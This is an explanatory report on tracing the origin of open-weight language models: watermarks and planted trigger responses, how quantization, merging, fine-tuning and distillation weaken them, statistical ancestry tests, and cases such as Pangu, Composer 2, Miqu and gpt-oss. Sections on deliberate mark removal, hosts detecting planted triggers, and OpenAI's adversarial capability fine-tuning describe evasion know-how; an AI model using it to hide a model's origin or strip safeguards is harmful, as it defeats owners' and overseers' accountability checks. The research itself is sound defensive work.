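*Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design in which rounding removes the mark. The researchers changed weights only within the range that rounds to the same 8-bit value. The marked models printed a notice at full precision and behaved normally once rounded, so people could use the model normally only in its quantized form. This worked on every test text with the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo and on 81 percent with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. After further training,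 the notice appeared only 0 to 2 percent of the time, or 8 to 15 percent in a version that needed a trigger. The rounded copy carried no mark, so this design can't trace a quantized release. The researchers also tested a notice that a trigger brings out only in the quantized copy, and it appeared 81 to 85 percent of the time.

### Reading noise in the weights from text

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, built a real system on much the same principle as the worked example. The owner adds small random noise to the weights of one layer and keeps a copy of the noise as the key. The test needs only a piece of text. The owner's program works out how the weights in that layer would have to change to make the text more likely, and checks whether those changes line up with the secret noise:

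$$\psi = \frac{\langle \xi, g \rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

Here *ξ* is the secret noise, *σ* is its typical size, and *g* is the direction of change that would make the text more likely. If the text is unrelated to the noise, *ψ* follows the standard bell curve exactly, no matter who or what wrote it. The owner can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5 percent of unrelated texts, and 2.33 flags 1 percent.

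This guarantee is unusual, and it is valuable where a false accusation would do serious harm, such as when a school suspects a student of cheating. The noise also did little damage. On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.1 percent with the mark and 63.0 percent without it, while two other models scored slightly higher with it. These differences were all roughly within the margin of error. The test works best when the owner knows the prompt, but it still works fairly well without it. Block and colleagues tested the effect of editing the text, but not of changing the model.

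### How marks in text survive ordinary changes

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, filled that gap. They marked Llama 2 7B in five ways, modified it, and had each version write 100 passages of 200 tokens. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, ran similar tests on Llama 3 8B and added a newer mark of their own, called OpenMark. The table gives the percentage of passages in which the owner would find the mark, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent:

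| Change to the model | Distilled green-list mark, Llama 2 7B | GaussMark, Llama 2 7B | Distilled green-list mark, Llama 3 8B | OpenMark, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ | 99 | 96 | 91 | 94 |
| Half the weights set to zero | 100 | 97 | 86 | 96 |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50 | 68 | 30 | 57 |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, briefly | 75 | 69 | 48 | 70 |
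| Fine-tuned on mathematics, for longer | 55 | 66 | 23 | 37 |

"Briefly" means 500 training steps for Llama 2 and 300 for Llama 3, and "for longer" means 2,500 and 1,500. With 100 passages, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten points. The two models also had different training and settings, so comparing marks within one model is safer than comparing them across the two.

Four-bit rounding and pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, barely affect these marks. Both procedures are designed to keep the model's outputs as they were, which also preserves the bias in its word choice. This helps a developer who publishes only a quantized copy. Gloaguen and colleagues stopped at 4 bits because the text from their models became too poor below that, so it is unclear how well the marks would survive in the 2-bit and 3-bit files that now work reasonably well.

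The effect of fine-tuning depends on how many weights it changes and on what data. After Llama 2 7B was trained on mathematics with adapters, the detection rate was still 99 percent for the green-list mark and 96 percent for GaussMark. Full fine-tuning on general web text did much more damage, cutting detection to 35 and 48 percent respectively after 500 steps, and to 22 and 29 percent after 2,500. The mark also fades fastest in text on the subject of the new training. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B lowered detection from about 98 percent to 15 to 25 percent on texts in that subject, and to 28 to 40 percent on other texts. These figures use a stricter false-positive rate of 1 percent.

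Merging is common because it combines the skills of several models without training, and Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They found that merging a marked model equally with its unmarked original cut GaussMark's detection from about 89 to 34 percent at the 1 percent rate.

They also found a partial remedy. At each step of planting the mark, their program mixes the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trains the model so that even the mixture writes marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by 25 points on average. It took about three times as much chip time as ordinary planting, but still only about 48 chip-hours for an 8-billion-weight model.

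A developer who never publishes the unmarked original has a better chance of detecting the mark after a merge. Outsiders can then merge the marked model only with other models, and most merges combine several descendants of the same marked release. For the same share of marked weights, detection was lower after merging with the original than after multi-stage merges of such descendants in 93 percent of the comparisons.

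The method in Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi's *OpenStamp* (2026) depends on the same secrecy. They add a mark to the model's last layer that makes different words more likely depending on the meaning of the text so far, so it partly survives paraphrasing. They detected the mark in at least 99 percent of texts at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and found it harder to remove by fine-tuning than earlier marks. But anyone with the original layer could subtract it from the marked one to expose the mark, so the method is no use for a model whose original weights are already public. It also lacks GaussMark's exact control of false positives.

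### False alarms

Xue and colleagues tested whether their detector's actual false-positive rate matched the nominal 1 percent. The detector wrongly flagged 1.06 percent of texts written by people, 1.28 percent of texts from the unmarked version of the same model, and 0.82 percent from an unrelated model. They also planted a separate OpenMark mark in each of three models. Each detector flagged 91 to 92 percent of its own model's texts and at most 1.3 percent of texts from the other two.

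Those are good results, but a 1 percent false positive rate is high for searching the internet. Suppose one document in a hundred comes from the marked model, and the detector finds 92 percent of those. Among 10,000 documents, it would flag 92 correctly and 99 incorrectly, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection at this threshold fell to 17 percent, and false alarms would outnumber correct flags by almost six to one.

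### Using many answers to identify a model

An owner can use many texts, rather than just one, to judge whether an online service runs a particular model. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a green-list mark only when answering in French. The owner sends the service 1,000 questions in French and runs one test on all the answers together.

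Suppose fine-tuning has weakened the mark so much that 26 percent of the tokens are green, instead of the 25 percent expected by chance. In one answer of 200 tokens, that is two extra green tokens, too few to notice when the standard deviation is about six. In 1,000 such answers, it is 2,000 extra tokens with a standard deviation of about 194, or ten standard deviations above chance, if we treat the tokens as independent. A modification can therefore make a mark useless for tracing single documents and still leave it strong enough to identify the model.

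The French mark passed every test that these researchers ran on three models with 1 to 8 billion weights, including after rounding to 4 bits, pruning of half the weights, and full fine-tuning. The test never flagged an unmarked model. Each setting had only five trials, and a mark that works 90 percent of the time would pass all five in 59 percent of cases. But the mark passed in every setting on all three models, so its true success rate must be high. Adding the mark slightly reduces a model's quality in French, by one to three points on a French benchmark.

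The two older kinds of planted response did much worse in the same tests. Both survived 8-bit rounding. At 4 bits, the eight-prompt mark still always worked, but the 1,024-question mark failed every time in Qwen 2.5 3B and four times out of five in Llama 3.1 8B. Pruning half the weights defeated both marks in all three models. Fine-tuning usually defeated them too, although the eight-prompt mark survived some runs in the largest model. A short instruction telling the chatbot which company runs it defeated the 1,024-question mark in the two larger models.

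Newer planted responses survive modification better. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect recognition after quantization, averaged over four models, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) found that most of its marks survived almost intact after fine-tuning on two question-and-answer datasets. The failures above therefore seem to come from how the older designs planted their responses, at least for quantization and light fine-tuning.

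### Marks after distillation

Marks are less likely to survive distillation than any change to the file, because the new model (the student) contains none of the weights of the old one (the teacher). *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains that only a mark in the outputs the student imitates can carry over. A pattern in the teacher's weights can't reach the student. Planted responses don't reach it either if it trains only on ordinary prompts, because it never sees the teacher's answers to the secret ones.

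Marks in word choice carry over, in weaker form, to a model trained on marked text. Xue and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B (the student) on text from another copy (the teacher) that followed the green-list rule. The teacher's text scored higher than unmarked text 99 percent of the time and the student's 84 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent. Both were copies of the same model, so a student built on a different model might pick up less of the mark.

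*TextSeal* (2026) uses the term "radioactive" for a mark that passes to models trained on marked text. In its tests, student models with 3 billion weights learned mathematics about as well from marked solutions as from unmarked ones, so a competitor would see no drop in quality that might reveal the mark. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student never sees the marked model's writing. It learns only from the scores the marked model gives its answers, but it still picks up a mark that remains detectable after further training.

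### Deliberate removal

People make most of the changes described so far for ordinary reasons, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin will choose whichever change harms the mark most. Even 500 steps of general fine-tuning, a modest amount of training, cut detection in single texts by more than half. Gloaguen and colleagues tested five marks on Llama 2 7B and judged one of them, called Unremovable, simple to remove because it requires an extra part that common models don't have.

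A suspicious host may also recognize planted responses. A language model screening traffic for unusual prompts and replies caught the eight-prompt mark and raised false alarms on fewer than 3 percent of normal exchanges. It caught none of the French questions or the 1,024 ordinary ones. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that attackers can also discover planted triggers inside a model and weaken them.

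The French mark survived all five attempts aimed specifically at it, including fine-tuning on French conversations and an instruction to reply only in English. Keeping it secret still matters, because a host who learned that the mark is in French could refuse all questions in French, though the host would lose every French-speaking customer.

A mark is easier to remove when the owner has only a text to examine. When another language model rewrote passages marked with OpenMark, detection at a 1 percent false-positive rate fell to 32 percent after one rewrite and 17 percent after three. *Radioactive Feedback* reports that targeted removal weakens its mark more than ordinary training does.

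Even a mark that survives modification proves only that a text or service comes from some descendant of the model. It doesn't identify who modified or ran the model, and anyone who downloads a marked model can make it write marked text. Someone could also plant a mark in another developer's model and claim to own the model, so Gloaguen and colleagues expect a court to want other evidence, such as training records. A file signature can help if the developer signs and dates a hash of the secret pattern before releasing the model, and reveals the pattern only in a dispute. Anyone who marks a downloaded copy will have a later date.

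## Tests of a model's ancestry that need no planted mark

Unlike planted marks, these ancestry tests work on models that are already public, because they rely on accidental effects of training.

### Why separately trained models differ

A model's weights start as random numbers. Training then shapes each neuron to respond to something, and the starting numbers largely determine which neuron responds to what. Since the order of the neurons in a layer doesn't affect the output, nothing pushes two training runs towards the same order. If neuron 500 in one model responds to dates, its nearest equivalent in a separately trained model could be anywhere in the layer.

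Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so if neuron 500 responded to dates before, it still does afterwards. Moving that role to another neuron would mean rebuilding part of the model, which fine-tuning does not reward.

At Stanford University, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the two sets of weights are independent. That is true if each model started from its own random numbers. The test has three steps:

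1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each neuron's weights in one are to each neuron's weights in the other.
2. Pair the neurons off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether neurons tend to pair with neurons of the same number.

The third step uses a rank correlation,

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where *h* is the number of neurons and *dᵢ* is the gap between neuron *i*'s number and its partner's. If every neuron pairs with its own number, *r* is 1. For unrelated models all pairings are equally likely, so *r* is close to zero, with a typical error of about one divided by the square root of *h*. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which makes the typical error 0.008. Even a faint match of 0.05 would be six standard errors above chance.

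The program converts *r* into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would match at least this well, and combines the p-values from all the layers. A p-value differs from the probability that the models are unrelated, which also depends on how plausible a link was beforehand. The p-value is exact if either model had ordinary training, so a developer who knows that its own model did doesn't have to trust the other developer.

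### Results on models with known histories

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs got p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could represent. The values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread between 0 and 1, as expected. One of the related models, Llemma, had gone through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

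To check whether similar training alone could trigger the test, the researchers also trained two models on the same data with different initial weights and data order. Across four checkpoints and four versions of the test, only one of the 16 p-values fell below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

The simple test fails if someone reorders the neurons, so a second version allows for reordering. In most current models, each neuron in the relevant part of a layer has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies their results together. Any reordering has to move both sets in the same way. The second version matches the two models' neurons twice, once with each set, and checks whether the matches agree. It has no exact guarantee, but it separated the same 69 related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated ones.

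The test also worked when the researchers tried to disguise the link. They replaced this part of a layer in Vicuna 7B, a descendant of Llama 2, with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate it. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test found the link in the replaced layer every time, with a largest p-value of about 10⁻²⁶. They didn't replace all the layers at once.

This version also works on pruned models because it can compare any layer with any other. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers the smaller model's 28 came from. Matching them took 896 comparisons, which at the threshold of one in 10,000 would produce about 0.09 false matches by chance.

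### Comparing answers when the weights are hidden

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for suspect models that are available only as online services. The researchers give the suspect and the possible parent the same unfinished sentences, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate", and count how often both choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models too.

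The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a given control. The program tests this for every control with

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_c}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}},$$

where *μ* is the agreement with the parent, *μ_c* the agreement with the control, *μ̄* their average and *T* the number of prompts. If the figures were 55 and 45 percent on 1,000 prompts, *z* would be about 4.5, which is strong evidence of a difference. To name a parent, the test has to reject the null hypothesis for every control, with a combined error rate of 5 percent.

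The researchers tried this on two collections from Hugging Face. One had 10 base models, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, and 100 fine-tuned descendants. The other had 57 smaller base models and 383 parent-child pairs. In the table, precision is the share of parents named by the test that were correct, and recall is the share of descendants whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
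|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, recall reached 89 and 82 percent. Using the 500 prompts on which known models disagree most gave similar accuracy, but the statistical guarantee no longer holds.

Precision falls as prompts are added, because the test measures similarity and, with enough prompts, picks up similarities that don't come from shared weights. For the same reason, precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls chosen at random, it fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the smaller ones. When the tester named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100 percent. But the wrong parents in that experiment were picked at random, so the result may not hold in a real dispute, where people accuse a company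 because its model already resembles another.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two separately trained models that the test by Nikolić and colleagues would have wrongly classified as related. Both were versions of Pythia 1.4B, a research model, and were trained on nearly the same data. They agreed on 79.8 percent of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1 percent. The test would have given the two versions a p-value of about one in 100,000. So a tiny p-value from this test isn't enough to support an accusation when two developers may have used much the same data.

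### Using the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by testing for something that two separate training runs almost never share. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model remembers text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. A descendant keeps some of this pattern. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the random order in which the developer's model saw its data. The statistic is the rank correlation

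$$\rho\left(\log\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right),$$

where *xᵢ* is a passage from the training data, *tᵢ* is its place in the order, and each *P* is the probability that a model gives to the passage. The reference is an unrelated model, which corrects for some passages being easier to predict than others. A model trained separately on exactly the same data in another order should show no correlation, so the false-positive rate is known exactly.

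The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1 in the main tests. To reach a p-value of one in 100 million with a correlation of 0.01 takes roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{5.6}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 314{,}000$$

passages. The researchers used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia models and one to five million for OLMo, another open research family.

Of 29 models fine-tuned from Pythia, 25 gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸. The four exceptions were all among the smallest models tested, and three of the four had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. All 12 models from the OLMo family had p-values below 10⁻⁴. The pattern was still detectable in one OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

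The researchers put the cost of querying a commercial service on this scale at $179 for 64 million tokens of passages, based on the May 2025 price of a small OpenAI model. If the service returns only text, without probabilities, the tester can estimate them from sampled answers. In a test on OLMo 7B with three million passages, one sample per passage was enough for a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. But a host might notice millions of requests built from training data, though it probably wouldn't notice a few thousand ordinary sentences.

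The larger obstacle is that the tester needs the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. A developer can run the test privately on its own records, but to convince a court or a journalist, it would have to disclose at least part of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing only the order of the Wikipedia articles.

Two other tests for identifying a model use only its text. The first counts phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens even for an unmodified model. The second compares the text with copies of the model that saw the data from the last stage of training in a different order. With 640 tokens from OLMo 2 7B, it gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but the results varied widely and the developer has to pay to retrain the copies.

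### From pairs of models to family trees

These tests could also help identify the parents of models on public sites, where descriptions are often missing or wrong. Kuditipudi and colleagues found one such error by accident. A widely used version of Pythia 2.8B is supposed to have been trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its answers matched the training order of the original dataset, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The file was probably mislabelled, and researchers who used it to study the effect of duplicates may have drawn the wrong conclusions.

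Reconstructing a full family tree is harder. The weight test can sort a collection into families, but it can't distinguish a parent and child from two children of one parent, and it doesn't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The test by Nikolić and colleagues gets a little further because it picks the most likely parent from a list. The true parent had the highest agreement in 93 percent of cases among the larger models and 89 percent among the smaller ones. However, the test works only if the list includes the true parent. The list in this study contained only base models, so a chain of several fine-tunings would appear as a single step.

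### Quantized, merged and distilled suspects

None of the three studies gives separate error rates for quantized suspects. But the arithmetic suggests that rounding hardly affects a comparison of weights. If the original weights have a standard deviation *σ* and the rounding step is *s*, the similarity between a neuron and its rounded copy is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2/(12\sigma^2)}}.$$

With the standard deviation of 0.3 and the step of 0.10 used earlier for planted marks, the similarity is 0.995. Even with a step four times as large, it is 0.93. Two unrelated neurons with 4,096 weights each typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the program should still pair neurons correctly.

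In one real case, Zhu and colleagues also linked Miqu 70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, with a p-value too small for the software to represent. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said in early 2024 that the leaked copy was quantized and that the company had trained the model from Llama 2. The test therefore seems to have worked even though quantization had reduced the precision of the weights.

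Comparing next tokens should also still work after rounding, at least if the rounding is moderate. Among the smaller models, two different base models chose the same token on 33 percent of prompts on average, and the most similar pair did so on 64 percent. Unsloth reports 72 percent agreement between its 1-bit Qwen3.8-27B and the original, which is higher than both, although it was measured on different text. At 4 bits the margin should be much wider.

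Averaging several fine-tuned versions of one base model leaves the neurons in the same positions, so the weight test should still find the base. The training-order study included merged models of this kind. These studies don't measure merges of models from different families, which are a harder case.

The weight test cannot detect distillation into a fresh model, because the student starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent even if it learned everything from the teacher. Its answers may still resemble the teacher's closely enough for the next-token test to flag it. Distillation should therefore produce a strong match in answers and no match in weights, but shared training data could produce the same result.

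### When some layers are missing

A partial release doesn't necessarily prevent a comparison of weights, because one copied layer is enough to show a link. The developer of the possible parent model has all of its own layers, so the comparison depends on which layers the suspect model's owner has published.

StripedHyena-Nous-7B reuses parts of Mistral 7B. In its first layer, one table of attention weights matched Mistral's with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, but two tables from another part of the same layer gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.72, which are no evidence of a match. If the owner had published only those two tables, a tester would have found no link to Mistral. A negative result on a partial release therefore applies only to the parts the tester could see.

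The test is harder for outside auditors than for the developer, because they need the same parts of both models. If one company withholds the first layers and the other withholds the last, the auditor can compare only the middle ones. Some versions of the test also run text through the whole model to see how each neuron responds, which is impossible without the first layers. The auditor would then have to use the version that reads the weights directly, or feed random numbers into a single layer.

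Query tests need a model that runs. A semi-open deployment can be queried only by someone with access to the protected hardware, and an incomplete file can't be queried at all. Locked weights are less of a problem, because the key to a Tiered Language Model moves so few weights that most neurons in an unlocked copy would still pair with the published ones.

All of these tests become less reliable when someone hides a model's origin. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) makes the same assumption. This newer method needs token probabilities from the parent model but only text from the suspect.

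### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published a model called Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused the company of building it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in the two models. The correlation averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Models known to descend from another had patterns nearly identical to their parents'.

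This is much weaker evidence than a match between neurons. The test reduces each table of millions of weights to one number, and the paper doesn't establish how often separately trained models would reach 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so a similar design or training method might explain part of the match. Pangu also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, and Yoon and colleagues could only guess that Huawei had replaced Qwen's tokenizer.

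The accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but anyone can use that code to train a new model from random weights.

Huawei denied the main charge on July 5. Its lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The company acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy survives.

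No public finding appears to have settled the matter. Both models' weights are available, so an independent group could compare them neuron by neuron. Huawei would find it very hard to explain away a clear match.

### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* adds that Moonshot staff found the two models split text into tokens identically. That match would prove little on its own, since a company can copy a model's tokenizer without using any of its weights.

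Cursor soon confirmed the link, so no statistical test was needed to establish the model's ancestry. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which summarizes the company's later paper on its method, Cursor took Kimi's open weights, trained them further on a large amount of code, and then used reinforcement learning.

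The remaining question was whether Cursor had met the licence's terms. According to BestHub, Kimi's licence lets companies build on the model but requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display its name prominently. BestHub argues that Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation clearly puts it over the limit, but the licence sets its limits by users and revenue. Deciding whether Cursor broke the licence would require its sales figures and any separate agreement with Moonshot, which a model's weights don't contain.

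## What happened to quantized and partial releases in practice

### Miqu, a quantized copy without its original

Mistral's Miqu model leaked in January 2024, but only in quantized form. This is the clearest real case of outsiders having a model's rounded weights while its developer kept the exact ones.

A user called "Miqu Dev" put the files on Hugging Face around January 28 under the name miqu-1-70b, as VentureBeat reported. Someone posted a link the same day on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People soon suspected the model was Mistral's because it used the company's prompt format and its name could stand for "Mistral quantized". Within days, Mensch confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made it quickly for a few customers and finished pre-training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September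 2023.

Miqu, a four-month-old model rounded to a few bits per weight, was still among the best models anyone could download. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early community tests in which Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, on most measures. It also beat the closed Mistral Medium on some tests and came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. VentureBeat reported that it approached GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. Enthusiasts ran these tests within a few days, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the rounding clearly hadn't reduced Miqu to a demonstration version.

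Users then converted the files to 16 bits. This restored none of the lost detail, so it is misleading to call the result "a good unquantized version", as one machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat did. But the conversion did let people train the model with ordinary software, as a user pointed out in *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. Over the following weeks, people published fine-tuned versions such as Senku-70B and merged ones such as Midnight Miqu.

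The discussion page takes its title from Mensch's response, a joking suggestion that the poster "might consider attribution". The Decoder saw no sign that Mistral meant to have the files removed. In the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*, another user asked for their removal, arguing that leaving the model up would discourage other companies from sharing theirs. Others replied that they would upload it again or spread it by torrent, which lets users send files directly to one another. No reply in the thread is recognizably from Hugging Face's staff, and the model was still online when VentureBeat published its article. Nobody tried a quick takedown, which might have slowed the spread a little.

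Mistral kept some legal power over Miqu because the model leaked without a licence, so a company that built a product on it risked a legal claim. The same would have been true of a full-precision leak. The rounding itself withheld the exact value of each weight, which users managed without.

### Whether the watermark identified the leaker

Mensch said that the leaked version was watermarked and came from a customer's employee. This suggests that Mistral might have used the watermark to trace the leak, but he didn't say so. Mistral hasn't explained what kind of watermark it was, whether each customer's copy had a different one, or whether anyone checked it.

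A mark shared by every copy would have been nearly useless for tracing the leak. It would have shown only that the model was Mistral's, which the company could establish by comparing the leaked weights with its own. A mark can identify one customer only if each copy has a different one. Such a mark can be short, since six bits form 64 patterns, enough to tell 50 customers apart. But Mistral may have identified the customer without a mark, perhaps because only one customer had that version or because the employee confessed.

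On Hugging Face, one user asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantized version, though the smallest of the leaked files might have been quantized again. That reply is consistent with Mensch's wording, but Mistral didn't confirm it. If it is right, Mistral could have checked that the watermark survived quantization before sharing the files. The 16-bit conversions wouldn't have affected such a watermark much, because they keep the rounded values. Later fine-tuning and merging could have weakened it.

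The public learned where Miqu came from through Mensch's statement. Zhu and colleagues later linked the weights to Llama 2 with a neuron-matching test that did not use any mark. Miqu is therefore a documented leak of a marked model, but it is not an example of a mark identifying the source.

### gpt-oss and the purpose of low precision

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 also reached the public at about 4 bits per weight, but by design. OpenAI did this to save memory, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each layer of these mixture-of-experts models contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. The larger model has 128 experts per layer and uses four per token. The experts contain more than 90 percent of the weights.

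OpenAI stored the experts in a format called MXFP4, in which 32 weights of 4 bits each share an 8-bit scale. That makes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. If the remaining weights take 16 bits each, the average for the larger model is

$$\frac{114.71 \times 4.25 + 2.12 \times 16}{116.83} \approx 4.46,$$

where the other figures are billions of weights. The published file is 65.3 GB, or 4.47 bits per weight, so the sum accounts for nearly all of it. At 16 bits throughout, the model would take up 234 GB and need at least three 80 GB chips. In its published form it fits on one.

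OpenAI did its post-training with the experts already in the 4-bit format, so the models learned to work with rounded weights. This kind of training normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so OpenAI may have a more precise version than the one it published. But the training improved the behaviour of the rounded model, so there is little reason to expect the more precise version to be much better.

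Despite their low precision, the gpt-oss models were capable by the standards of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that the larger model performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of the company's closed reasoning models. People could also modify the models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), the download page for the smaller model, states that users can fine-tune it on consumer hardware and the larger model on a single machine with H100 chips. Such a machine usually has eight chips with 640 GB of memory in total. Ordinary fine-tuning of all 117 billion weights in the larger model would need about 1,400 GB, at 12 bytes per weight, so fine-tuning it on one machine must require adapters or another memory-saving method.

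A user with more hardware can retrain a model in 16 bits and then shrink the result. *Weights conversion*, documentation from the cloud company Nebius, provides a program that turns a 16-bit gpt-oss model back into the 4-bit format, so the retrained model still fits on one chip.

Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, an analysis in a newsletter about open models, predicted that researchers would find OpenAI's models awkward to study because they combined many experts with low precision. It recommended small base models of 1 to 7 billion weights without experts, which OpenAI didn't offer. The format may therefore have inconvenienced researchers more than people who only wanted to run the models.

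### What OpenAI relied on instead

OpenAI wrote in its model card that determined attackers could retrain the models and that it couldn't then revoke access. It therefore based its case for publishing the models on what they could do after such retraining.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions in which a program has to find hidden text. They then compared the modified models with other open and closed models.

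Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. The modified gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. According to OpenAI's model card, though, at least one existing open model came close to it on most of the biology tests without any special training.

OpenAI's test is better evidence for a release decision than a test of refusals because it measures what an attacker could get from the weights, rather than how the model behaves as released. OpenAI also has more skill and computing power than most attackers. But it was judging its own product, though with outside advice, and the result holds only for 2025 training methods. Anyone who kept the weights can now try better methods on them.

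OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological information out of the pre-training data. Rounding the weights can't undo this, as it can with unlearning, because the model never saw the information. A user can still supply it through new training or web access, which is why the test included browsing.

OpenAI withheld the base model, the version from before post-training. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reported that, within two weeks of the release, the researcher Jack Morris published a version of the smaller model that behaves like a base model and answers with fewer restrictions. It is uncertain how closely his version resembles OpenAI's own base model, since only OpenAI can compare them.

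OpenAI also withheld most details of the training data and methods, according to *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2*. Nobody can fully work these out from the weights, so a competitor can build on gpt-oss but can't repeat the training run, which took 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model.

### Kimi and DeepSeek

Chinese developers have adopted low-precision releases at much larger sizes. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, to work with experts stored at 4 bits, and used the same method for Kimi K2.5. The company presented this as a way to generate text about twice as fast. DeepSeek's V4 Flash Vision stores 305 billion weights in 168 GB, or about 4.4 bits per weight.

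| Model | Weights | Published size | Average bits per weight | Size at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 13.7 GB | 5.3 | 42 GB |
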